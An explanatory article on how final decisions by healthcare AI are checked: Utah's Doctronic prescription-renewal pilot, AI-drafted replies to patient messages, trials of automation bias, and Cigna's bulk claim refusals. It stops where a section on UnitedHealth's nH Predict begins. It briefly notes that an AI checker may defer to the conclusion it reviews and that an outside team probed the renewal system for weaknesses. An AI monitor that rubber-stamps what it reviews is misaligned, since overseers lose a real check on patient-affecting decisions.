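# Auditing the final decisions of healthcare AI agents: who checks them and how

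## What a final decision is and how it can be checked

Auditing a healthcare artificial intelligence (AI) system means checking the decisions it makes or shapes about patients, such as who gets a drug, which scan an insurer pays for, or whether an abnormal image leads to a referral. Hospitals, insurers and telehealth companies now use AI at many of these points. Some clinics use it to draft replies to patients' messages, and a company in Utah uses it to process prescription renewals. Insurers use it to evaluate requests for prior authorization, an insurer's decision before treatment on whether it will pay, according to *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Health Policy* (2026), an overview from the US health policy research organisation KFF. Human review is central to many proposals for governing these uses. KFF asks who the reviewers are and how they can override the software. The answers depend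 on which decision a reviewer examines, and when.

### One renewal, from request to pharmacy

Doctronic, a US telehealth company, runs the Utah renewal pilot. The steps below follow the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The parties signed it in October 2025, although the word "draft" remains in its heading. Suppose a patient takes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug on the pilot's list of permitted medicines, and the prescription has run out.

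The patient opens an account, and an outside identity service confirms who they are. They upload a photograph of the old label or the pill bottle. The software reads the name, drug and dose from the image, matches the name to the verified identity, and checks for more recent records in Surescripts, a network that carries prescription records between prescribers and pharmacies. It then asks what a doctor would ask: what the drug is for, whether it works, what side effects the patient has noticed, which other medicines and supplements they take, whether they have new allergies or illnesses, and whether they have had the lab tests the drug requires. After this preparation, the software compares the answers with clinical guidelines and decides whether renewal is appropriate. If it is, the software sends the prescription to the patient's pharmacy.

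That transmission is the final decision, meaning the choice that takes effect on a patient or a claim, as distinct from the suggestions and steps that led to it. It gives a patient who had no current prescription one that a pharmacist may fill. If a doctor must accept the software's conclusion before the transmission, as in the pilot for its first patients, the conclusion is a suggestion and the doctor's acceptance is the final decision, even though the software is the same.

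The doctor named on a prescription may not be the person who decided to issue it. Under the agreement, Utah's licensing division will not pursue a company clinician who relies on the software, acts solely as the "named prescriber" and has no direct contact with the patient.

Refusals are also final decisions, and they are easier to overlook. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, the patient's answers conflict, or the case is too complex, the software hands the renewal to a licensed doctor, who decides it. This is called escalation, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for it at any point. But if the software cannot read the patient's label or match their name, it gives them a message with the address of technical support. The patient then leaves without the drug, even though nobody has judged the renewal unsafe.

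The renewal software is an agent, meaning an AI system that carries out several steps towards a goal and can act through other systems, for example by sending a prescription to a pharmacy. *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) describes such systems by four components: planning (breaking a goal into steps), action (using databases and other tools), reflection (evaluating results) and memory (keeping context over time). The paper also makes clinical approval of high-impact decisions part of what "agent" means. That condition is better left out of the definition because deployments differ in whether anyone approves the decisions.

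Several of the most disputed systems are not agents. Software that examines a photograph of the retina and reports whether the patient needs a specialist is a classifier, which takes one input and outputs one label. Insurers have used software that applies fixed rules to sort claims for refusal. These systems belong in the same discussion because they raised the same auditing problem earlier. Their outputs took effect on large numbers of people while humans gave each case little or no attention.

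Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, argue that with agents, evaluators may now face a sequence of models, data sources, tools and human interventions instead of a single model with a single output. A dose misread at the photograph stage can pass through every later step and reach the pharmacy looking like a sound renewal.

### When a check can happen

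American billing codes class AI services as assistive, augmentative or autonomous, depending on how much clinical work the algorithm does, according to the National Law Review's *American Medical Association's New AI Billing Codes Draw Nursing Opposition*. When a human checks the result is a separate question, and it can matter more to patients than how much work the software does.

Under prior approval, which is unrelated to an insurer's prior authorization, a human must accept the decision before it takes effect. It is the only human check that can stop a wrong decision before it reaches anyone, though the approver may still miss the error. It makes every patient wait, including those whose renewals were correct. A clinician must also act on every decision, so the number of clinicians limits the number of decisions.

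In retrospective review, a human examines the decision after it has taken effect. Reviewers who examine every case may catch every error they are able to recognise, but they can only limit the harm, and how much they can limit it depends on how fast it arrives. If a doctor finds three days later that a 90-day supply of lisinopril was a mistake, a phone call can still prevent most of the harm. If an insurer refuses an urgent scan and a reviewer reverses the refusal the following month, it may be too late to help the patient.

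Sampled review is retrospective review of a fraction of decisions, chosen at random or by risk. If, for example, a system wrongly renews 20 of 10,000 prescriptions in a month and reviewers examine a random tenth, they will see 2 of the 20 errors on average. If one grave type of error occurs three times that month, the chance that the sample misses all three is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 percent. A random sample is better suited to estimating how often the system errs, but even reviewers who find no errors in 300 random decisions cannot rule out an error rate of 1 percent, since at that rate about one such sample in twenty would contain no errors. Choosing cases by risk catches more errors but biases the estimate, unless reviewers also draw some cases at random.

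Checking a sample of decisions mostly prevents harm to future patients. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, in which people monitor many outputs and then retrain or redesign the system. Some faults can be found only through systemic oversight. KFF describes a commercial algorithm that gave Black patients the same risk scores as White patients who were less sick, because it used past health spending to estimate medical need. A clinician approving those scores one at a time would have found each one plausible.

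In a staged release, a system can also move from prior approval to retrospective review and then to sampled review as it meets set conditions. The Utah renewal pilot follows such a plan.

### Who can check, and what they stand to gain

| Checker | Interest in the result |
|---|---|
| Treating clinician | Answers for the patient's care, but has little time, and accepting the output clears the queue |
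| The company's own doctors | Draw their pay from the firm whose product they grade |
| An insurer's medical director (a doctor who rules on coverage) | Works for an employer that saves money when a refusal stands |
| Pharmacist | Answers for what the pharmacy dispenses; the pharmacy earns from dispensing, and queries cost time |
| Hospital committee | Answers for patient safety, but may have chosen the system itself |
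| Regulator | Has a duty to the public, and a reputation tied to programmes it has approved |
| Outside evaluator | Depends on whoever pays, supplies the data and controls publication |
| Another program | Has no stake of its own, though its maker may have one |

Doctronic's own doctors do most of the checking in Utah. A pharmacist who doubts a renewal escalates it to a Doctronic physician. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* notes that the early results are based on reviews by the company's physicians, though the state has begun an independent review. Doctronic charges patients only $4 per renewal, which it says covers identity checks and the retrieval of records, Medical Economics (2026) reports. Its larger commercial interest is probably in showing that the software no longer needs a doctor's approval, and its doctors' agreement with the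 software is part of that evidence.

Pharmacists are further from the company, and they have information that the software lacks. A commentator quoted in Drug Topics (2026) points out that a pharmacist knows all the medicines a patient is collecting and can take the blood pressure of someone who wants more lisinopril, which the Doctronic system cannot do. But a busy pharmacist may not make these checks when a prescription looks routine.

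Public bodies also disagree with one another. The Utah Medical Board (2026) objected that the agreement had gone ahead without its advice. In reply, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026), the parent of the office that signed the agreement, denied any interest in the financial outcomes of any company. That denial addresses money but not whether an agency can judge its own experiment impartially, which is one reason to want outside reviewers. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page for the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an outside team has already attacked the renewal system to find its weak points and reported potential vulnerabilities.

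*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* (Liu and Liu, 2026) proposes that hospitals define in advance what triggers a review and allow a named person outside the team that deployed the system to invoke it. This rule would reduce the committee's control.

An automated checker is software, either fixed rules or a second AI model, that examines every decision, which no human on the list can do, and flags some for humans. The Utah agreement provides for one, a language model that reviews all patient interactions. The weakness of an AI checker is that it may defer to the conclusion it reviews. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* warns that an agent asked to verify a clinician's tentative diagnosis may confirm it because the clinician proposed it. A model that grades another model's confident conclusion could plausibly fail in the same way.

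### Wrong approvals and wrong refusals

The blood pressure of the patient on lisinopril may have risen since the last visit. If the software then renews the old dose, its wrong approval harms the patient, who stays on a treatment that no longer works. The Medical Board's central worry is that, without reassessment, people may stay on outdated or suboptimal therapy "for months or years".

An insurer loses money when it wrongly approves care and saves money when it wrongly refuses it. Suppose a doctor requests a stay in a rehabilitation hospital after a stroke. If the insurer approves a stay that the patient did not need, the people who pay premiums eventually lose money too. If it refuses a stay that the patient did need, the patient goes home too early and may not recover as well. Texas legislators wrote Senate Bill 815 around that asymmetry. The Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions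 Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes the law, which bars insurers from using AI to "make, wholly or partly, an adverse determination" but does not apply that ban to approvals. It also lets the state insurance department audit insurers' systems.

Any audit therefore has to count the two errors separately. The usual measure is the agreement rate, the share of reviewed decisions that the human reviewer would also have made. If a system approves 900 of 1,000 requests and refuses 100, and reviewers agree with 98 percent of the approvals and 60 percent of the refusals, the combined rate is still about 94 percent. A reader who sees only that figure will not learn that reviewers disagreed with 40 of the refusals. The Utah agreement requires Doctronic to report one rate for acceptances and another for denials. Refusals also need extra attention because a pharmacist sees an approved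 prescription, while a refused patient may give up before a second professional sees the case.

### Automation bias

All of these checks assume that the human forms their own judgement, but people tend to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, which is called automation bias. Even diligent clinicians can do this, because when software is nearly always right, searching for a rare error takes minutes they could spend on other patients.

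The bias distorts the agreement rate as well as patient care. A high rate alone doesn't show whether the software is accurate or whether reviewers who saw its answer first went along with it. To find out, auditors can have reviewers decide before they see the output, or plant known errors and count how many get past the reviewers, as researchers have done with AI-drafted replies to patients.

Telling clinicians to be careful does little good if they do not know what to watch. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* argues that clinicians cannot reliably oversee an agent's actions unless they understand which actions it may take. Gaube and colleagues describe a worse case, in which an organisation makes a person responsible for preventing harm but gives them no real power to do so. The person's signature then creates an illusion of control, and that person takes the blame.

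### What a record must hold

A reviewer can judge a decision only if someone kept enough information to reconstruct it. Under the Utah agreement, every decision point is to be logged and open to review, but the agreement does not specify what an entry must contain.

The first is the data the software received, including any searches that found nothing. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's existing electronic health record. This access matters to auditors too. If a patient forgets to mention kidney disease and the software has no access to the chart, a reviewer who does have the chart will call the renewal wrong, even though the software may have applied the guidelines correctly to the data it had. The fix is then better data rather than a different model.

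The record also needs to include the versions of the model, the guidelines, the escalation thresholds and the list of permitted drugs. Doctronic's proposal provides for regular updates to guidelines and safety parameters, so the system may have approved one renewal in March and another in June under different rules. Without version numbers, nobody can tell whether an error came from a version that is still in use.

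The reviewer also needs the output exactly as the software produced it, including any warnings. A summary written afterwards is not enough, because the reviewer needs to know what the approving doctor had on the screen.

Finally, the log should record which person reviewed the case, whether they accepted, changed, escalated or reversed the decision, and how long they spent on it. Review time is a crude measure, since a case can sit open while the doctor is elsewhere. Very short times are more informative, because nobody reads a full medication history in a few seconds. Liu and Liu treat repeated overrides as a warning sign that should prompt a review of the system. A long run with no overrides also deserves a look. Both patterns are visible only if the log records what the reviewers did.

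Patients also have a use for the record. Liu and Liu want patients to be able to find out that AI was involved, challenge the result and have a human reconsider it. The Utah agreement leaves privacy law in force, but it exempts Doctronic's software from the usual telehealth duty to generate, maintain and make available the patient's medical records. The agreement does not specify who may see the decision log.

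## Replies to patients that AI drafts and clinicians sign

Patients in the US can usually write to their clinicians between visits through a patient portal, a messaging service linked to their health record. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly 90 percent of US health systems have a portal, and that message volume rose 157 percent above its pre-pandemic level during COVID-19. Clinicians often answer these messages after hours. Several health systems have responded with software that drafts replies, which a clinician must approve before they are sent. Clinicians are fairly well placed to check these drafts, because the texts are short and clinicians have the training to judge them.

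### From the patient's message to the send button

Hu and colleagues reviewed 23 studies, seven of which examined live use. All seven used health record software from the US company Epic, with OpenAI's GPT-4 writing the drafts. The patient's message arrives in the clinician's inbox with a draft reply below it, and the clinician chooses "Start with Draft" or "Start Blank Reply". Those who start with the draft can edit it or send it unchanged. The software cannot send anything itself, so it is not an agent, and the clinician makes the final decision.

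A clinician can sign an AI-drafted reply with one click, but checking it properly takes longer. Suppose a woman writes that her calf has been sore and swollen since a long flight, and the draft recommends rest and ice. Nothing in the draft is false, but it lacks a warning to get urgent care for a possible blood clot. To notice the omission, the clinician has to think about her message as if no draft existed.

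Clinicians do not use most of the drafts. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the audit logs of 75 professionals at a large New York health system and found that they used 19.4 percent of drafts. English and colleagues recorded 12 percent in one of the pilots that Hu and colleagues review. Afshar and colleagues recorded 17.5 percent at first and 35.8 percent in a follow-up that added nurses.

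The drafts have also not clearly saved clinicians time. Garcia and colleagues found no change in the time clinicians spent reading or writing, although the clinicians reported less exhaustion. Tai-Seale and colleagues found that reading time increased. Dartmouth College's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) attributes this partly to errors and superfluous details in the drafts, which doctors have to edit. This is a problem for prior approval, because hospitals buy the software to save clinicians time, and the easiest way for a clinician to save time is to check the drafts less.

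### Twenty doctors and four planted errors

Biro and colleagues tested the approval step directly in a simulation that *npj Digital Medicine* published in 2025. As Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports, they recruited 20 practising primary-care doctors around Baltimore and Washington and asked each to review and edit 18 AI-written replies to common patient messages. Four of the drafts contained significant errors, which called for different kinds of attention:

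| Error in the draft | What a doctor needed to catch it |
|---|---|
| A typo in the name of a medicine | Close reading |
| Outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination | Knowledge of the current guidance |
| No recognition of urgent signs of a possible blood clot | Noticing that a warning was missing |
| A child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, dismissed as a stomach bug | Thinking of a diagnosis the draft did not mention |

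At least 65 percent of the 20 doctors missed each of the four errors, and only one doctor caught them all. Five flagged the problem in the reply about the sick child. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited.

At least 13 of the 20 doctors missed each error, but at most nine sent the faulty draft unedited, so at least four doctors per faulty draft changed something else and still missed the error. An auditor who took edits as proof of careful review would have passed their replies.

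In a survey afterwards, 90 percent of the doctors said they trusted the tool's performance and 75 percent believed the drafts were safe to use. Biro and colleagues suspect that the 14 sound drafts made the doctors less vigilant. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, uses the term automation complacency for people's tendency to monitor a system less closely when it is usually right. The agency also describes functional fixedness, in which a plausible first answer makes it harder to think of another. That would fit the child's case, since a stomach bug is a reasonable guess for a child who is vomiting.

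The simulation was small, with 20 doctors, and its patients were fictitious. Clinicians treating real patients may take more care, and they may know the patient. But they could also catch a smaller share of errors than these doctors did, if complacency grows as errors become rarer. More than a fifth of the simulation's drafts were wrong, while in an earlier study of AI replies, described in Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and opportunities for generative AI in patient messaging systems*, 7 percent were unsafe if left unedited. The reported figures also don't show how often the same doctors would have made similar mistakes in replies they wrote themselves.

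### Randomised trials of wrong advice

Randomised trials can isolate the effect of wrong advice on a doctor's judgement. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes the protocol for a trial in Pakistan, and *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results. The 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with recommendations from ChatGPT-4o that they were free to ignore. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70 percent of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI steers clinicians wrong*.

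Three doctors who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers. The group given error-free advice averaged 84.9 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given flawed advice averaged 73.3 percent, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases in the first group and 76.1 percent in the second. These averages include three cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the other three cases, they lowered them by about 28 points there.

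Doctors in the trial were still vulnerable after 20 hours of training, even when they could ignore the software. Every participant had the training, so the trial cannot show how much it helped.

Long experience in the specialty also protects clinicians only partly against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate mammograms beside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Among very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

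The Pakistani trial compared bad advice with good advice, so it does not show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review about medical education, cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline.

None of these trials involved replies to patients. Their participants had to produce their own diagnosis or rating, whereas a clinician with a full inbox can send a finished draft without forming a view. Clinician review therefore probably protects less against AI errors in the inbox than it did in the trials, although many portal messages are about simpler matters than a difficult diagnosis.

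### How many wrong replies get through

Suppose AI drafts 1,000 replies, 5 percent of them are wrong, and clinicians start from every draft and catch 40 percent of the errors. They correct 20 of the 50 wrong drafts and send the other 30, so 3 percent of the replies patients receive are wrong. This is the residual error rate. The assumed 5 percent error rate is lower than the 7 percent in the earlier study, and the assumed 40 percent catch rate is higher than that for any error in the simulation by Biro and colleagues, where the maximum was 35 percent.

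A better model would reduce the number of wrong replies clinicians send, but perhaps by less than its maker expects. If the share of wrong drafts halves from 5 to 2.5 percent and clinicians still catch 40 percent of them, the number of wrong replies sent per 1,000 drafts falls from 30 to 15. If clinicians also become less watchful and catch only 20 percent, it falls to 20.

If clinicians start from only a fifth of the drafts, and errors are as common in those as in the rest, the number of wrong replies that come from AI drafts falls from 30 to six. The clinicians write the other 800 replies themselves and make their own mistakes in them.

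### The case against relying on the clinician

Two articles in leading medical journals in 2026 argued that a clinician's approval is a weak safeguard. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, 2026), published in the BMJ, begins with a specialist who examines a thyroid nodule by ultrasound and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If the specialist accepts the flag, the patient may receive unnecessary care. The specialist is formally free to override it, but doing so is more burdensome than accepting it, because they must document and justify the decision and risk liability for a delayed cancer diagnosis if the software was right.

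Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. They object that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who are already short of time and cannot inspect how the systems work. The thyroid example applies only partly to drafted replies. Clinicians usually don't have to justify deleting a bad draft, so they are more likely to let an error through because of haste or trust in the draft than because they fear liability.

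In *Who's really in the loop?*, a *Lancet* Viewpoint, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) call human oversight "symbolic reassurance". They agree that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an algorithm's output, and add that constant human availability is unrealistic in many poorer countries, where each clinician cares for very large numbers of patients. Another of their objections would hold even if reviewers had plenty of time. AI can spread existing inequities at great scale, and a single reviewer, who is presumed to be neutral, may not be able to see them, as with the risk scores that understated Black patients' needs.

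Both articles are arguments rather than experiments. The trials above support the articles' claim about clinicians deferring to software, but did not test the one about inequity. To test it, an auditor would have to compare replies across groups of patients.

Abulibdeh and colleagues want to move liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools, and to give community bodies the authority to suspend harmful systems. Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla also questioned human review in a JAMA essay in August 2026. They argued that where AI alone is consistently better than humans alone, people who try to correct its errors are likely to make the results worse, Medical Economics reports.

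In the worked example, clinicians correct 20 of the 50 wrong drafts, but they also review 950 sound ones. If they introduce an error into more than about 2 percent of the sound drafts, they add more errors than they remove. An audit therefore has to count the errors reviewers introduce as well as the ones they catch.

The essay's condition, that AI alone is consistently better, is disputed. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), in BMJ Digital Health & AI, accepts that AI systems alone can outperform humans who have access to them on complex medical reasoning tasks. It adds that such tasks do not reflect the breadth of clinical practice, and that many of the human participants had never used advanced generative AI. For replies to patients, some evidence points the other way. In a study of 21 questions about retinal disease by Tailor and colleagues, summarised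 by Hu and colleagues, answers that specialists wrote with GPT-4's help scored best for quality, ahead of those from any AI system alone. The study is small, and its models are now old.

### What clinicians correct, and the errors they make alone

One argument for prior approval is that clinicians change AI drafts a great deal before sending them. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies and reports a near-universal need for clinician edits in real-world pilots. In the pilot by Afshar and colleagues, clinicians used only 2.6 percent of drafts with little or no editing. Doctors in the study by Tai-Seale and colleagues tended to keep the pleasantries and rewrite the substance.

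This is good evidence that clinicians in live pilots did not simply approve drafts as written. They could also discard a draft they disliked, whereas Biro and colleagues asked their participants to work through all 18. But the amount of editing does not measure the catch rate, because a clinician may cut three friendly sentences and leave a wrong dose in the fourth. Measuring the catch rate requires knowing which drafts were wrong.

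The other defence is that doctors also make mistakes without software. In the Pakistani trial, even doctors given error-free advice named the wrong leading diagnosis in almost one case in ten. Hu and colleagues found that reviewers often rated the information in AI drafts as comparable in quality to that in clinicians' replies. The 30 wrong replies in the worked example therefore count against the software only if clinicians writing on their own would have sent fewer.

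Clinicians make mistakes too, which is a reason to accept imperfect AI drafts but also a reason to trust clinicians' review of them less. An opinion piece from Medical Protection (2025), an organisation that defends doctors and dentists in legal disputes, argues that stress, fatigue, workload and commercial pressure already make human judgement a weak spot in clinical safety, and that treating it as the ultimate safeguard overestimates its reliability. Which consideration matters more depends on the error rate of the replies patients receive. A hospital could estimate that rate by having independent clinicians grade a random sample of sent replies, some written from AI drafts and some from scratch, without telling the graders which are which.

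### Planting errors, limiting volume and showing the evidence

A clinic can use Biro and colleagues' method as a routine measurement. Someone outside the team that runs the software writes faulty drafts, modelled on mistakes the software has made, and attaches them to messages from invented patients. The software adds a few of these to each clinician's inbox. If the clinician presses send, the software blocks the message and shows them what they missed. The block is essential because a faulty draft attached to the wrong message could otherwise reach a real patient. The catch rate is the share of planted errors that clinicians catch.

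Such a programme needs many planted errors to produce a useful estimate. If one doctor catches four out of ten, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. If a department catches 40 out of 100, the range narrows to about 30 to 50 percent. The measurement is therefore better suited to judging a department's procedure than to ranking its doctors. The choice of errors also matters, because catching misspelled drug names is weak evidence that clinicians would notice a missing warning. Clinicians who know about the programme may also read more carefully while it runs, which is good for patients but means the result may not hold after it ends.

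Limiting the number of drafts would address the lack of time to check them. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a 2026 commentary by van de Sande, Economou-Zavlanos and van Genderen, who set four conditions for effective human judgement: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. Time is the easiest to quantify. At two minutes each, 1,000 drafts take more than 33 hours to check. A clinic that sets aside ten hours can check only 300 at that rate, and would have to spend less time on each to check them all. AHRQ notes that people over-rely on automation particularly under time pressure and high workload, which supports a limit but does not establish what the limit should be. Without one, reviews can shrink to seconds, as they have at some insurers.

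A limit may make patients wait longer or require clinicians to write more replies by hand. The New York software drafted replies to every message, including the 80 percent that received no response. If it could identify even some of those messages and not draft replies to them, clinicians would have less to read, apparently with no loss to patients.

The third remedy is to show the source evidence beside the draft, so that a clinician can check a statement without searching the record. If the draft names a medicine, the screen could show the patient's medication list next to it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to an algorithm more as its output becomes harder to verify, so making the draft easier to check should help somewhat. The same review reports that the software's own explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and can increase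 trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation from the model may repeat the draft's error in more detail, whereas the medication list is independent of the draft.

How much information to show clinicians is still an open question. Goodman and Morgan (2026), in *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, call for studies of how AI systems should pass information to doctors, because too little could leave patients without care they need and too much could bury important details. Source evidence also doesn't reveal omissions, such as two of the four planted errors. A link to the record can support a sentence in the draft, but if the draft leaves out a warning about a blood clot, there is no sentence to link. Those omissions call for a separate check of the patient's message for danger signs.

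A randomised trial has tested one of these ideas, a warning about the reliability of each recommendation. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports on 72 AI-trained doctors who each judged six written cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The recommendations for three of the cases contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy score with a red, amber or green light. The score averaged ratings from three language models of different families. The doctors who saw this information scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9), so the true benefit could be small.

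The trial tested the two cues together, so its main result does not separate their effects. The lights could also make a busy clinician more likely to send a flawed draft, because a draft gets a green light when all three models overlook the same missing warning. A clinic that adopts the lights should therefore plant some of its test errors in drafts marked green.

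## Insurance refusals signed by doctors in bulk

A clinician who approves an AI-drafted reply can see the patient's message, but former employees of one large US health insurer say its doctors have signed refusals in batches without opening the patients' files. Two proposed class actions, one against Cigna and one against UnitedHealth, concern whether the insurers broke a promise that doctors would make such decisions. Neither has reached trial, and the judges have made few findings about what the insurers did.

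### How a request becomes a refusal

Insurers can refuse payment at different points in a patient's care. If an insurer refuses prior authorization, the patient may go without treatment. A claim is a bill sent after treatment, with codes for the diagnosis and the procedure, so a refusal leaves the patient or the provider with the cost. An insurer can also stop paying during care, for instance when it decides that someone recovering in a nursing facility no longer needs to be there.

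Some refusals require no medical judgement. Cigna refused a claim from one of the patients who sued it, saying the procedure code was "missing or invalid". A doctor signs the refusal when the insurer wants to reject care as not medically necessary. Many states require a company doctor to review such a refusal before it goes out, according to *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), an investigation by ProPublica, a US non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum. Typically a nurse screens the claim, and a medical director then decides it. Regulators told the reporters that they expect the medical director to examine the patient's records, consult the coverage policy and apply medical expertise.

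On paper, then, every refusal on medical grounds has a doctor's prior approval.

### Cigna's PxDx list

Cigna's PxDx (procedure-to-diagnosis) list pairs tests and procedures with the illnesses for which the insurer will pay for them. A team under Alan Muney, a former paediatrician who advised insurers on savings, created it more than a decade ago. Software compared the codes on each claim with the list. Cigna says this let it pay automatically when the diagnosis code was correct. When the codes did not match, the software marked the claim for refusal and sent it to a medical director, who signed many refusals at once. One former Cigna doctor told ProPublica, "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time."

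Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in bulk over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in the first two months of that year, about 40 hours' work at that pace. At five minutes per claim, reviewing the 300,000 claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or nearly 80 doctors working full time for two months.

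Cigna had a financial reason not to hire them. Former executives said that refusing a claim the usual way can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many of the tests on the list. Before PxDx, it was often cheaper to pay such claims without looking at them. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for damage to the nerves that control functions such as heart rate and sweating. It expected to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year that it had been paying and to save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per refusal, and it added the test. Cigna estimated that only 5 percent of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. If that held for the nerve test, about 16,900 refusals a year would stand without anyone looking at them again.

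Muney defends the list as a cheap way to find claims that Cigna had a right to refuse, and argues that everyone gains when insurers do not pay for unneeded care. Spending $300 to decide whether to pay for a $350 test would make little sense. That is a reason to avoid detailed review of small claims, but it does not justify presenting a mismatch of codes as a doctor's judgement. An insurer could instead pay the claim, or ask the provider to correct or explain the diagnosis before refusing. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public insurance programmes, automatically block wrongly coded claims but do not use that system to refuse payment on medical grounds.

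The case of Nick van Terheyden, a physician, shows what a code can leave out. He had persistent bone pain, his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay $350 for the test. When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because his records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test. Seven months after the blood test, an outside doctor reviewed his record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

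Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it had built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that PxDx did not deny anyone care because the reviews took place after treatment. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admitted using it to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions, the company said that medical directors reviewed the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and "other basic information" on the claim before approving a refusal. It called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but did not offer another.

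Cigna's description does not mention the patient's medical record. Even by the company's account, the doctor was largely repeating the software's comparison of codes with the policy. That can catch a claim the software matched wrongly, but it cannot reveal that a patient's history justifies a test outside the list. A doctor's review seems most useful for catching this second kind of error.

### What the court in the Cigna case has decided

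Six patients brought the California case, *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna*, in 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide questions of medical necessity. Cigna argued that medical directors did decide, because they used PxDx. The *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) rejected that reading. In the judge's view, the promise does not allow an algorithm to make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

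The judge was interpreting the plan's wording and, at that stage, had to accept the patients' allegations as true, so he did not decide whether Cigna's doctors spent 1.2 seconds on each claim or failed to review them. He let two claims proceed, one that Cigna breached its duties under ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans, and one that it broke California's unfair competition law. He dismissed the claim for the refused benefits themselves. No court has therefore decided that a PxDx refusal was medically wrong, and the remaining dispute is about how Cigna made its decisions. An audit also needs to check whether a refusal was correct separately from how it was made, because a doctor can refuse a claim correctly without reading it or wrongly after studying it for half an hour.

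The judge made one finding from evidence, and it went against the patients. A Cigna medical officer stated under oath that PxDx refusals always produce a separate letter listing the services, the diagnosis codes and the policy applied. Three of the six patients had no such letter and offered no evidence to rebut hers, so the judge concluded that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. Their refusals had therefore come from some other process. Patients cannot tell from a refusal alone whether a doctor studied the claim, so an outside auditor needs the insurer's logs.

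One of the three patients whose claims had survived dropped out of the case in August 2026, leaving two named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Only one of them still has a claim under California law. In the same filing, the parties reported that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that lawyers have questioned several of its witnesses. They asked the court to give the patients until 29 October 2026 to ask to represent a wider class. The existing schedule sets trial for November 2027. A second proposed class action over PxDx, *Snyder v. Cigna*, is under way in Connecticut and shares witnesses with the California case.

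### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

PxDx compares codes with a fixed list, while nH Predict, a program from UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, uses records of earlier patients to estimate how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth has used it since July 2019 for members of its Medicare Advantage plans, which are private alternatives to the public Medicare programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over.

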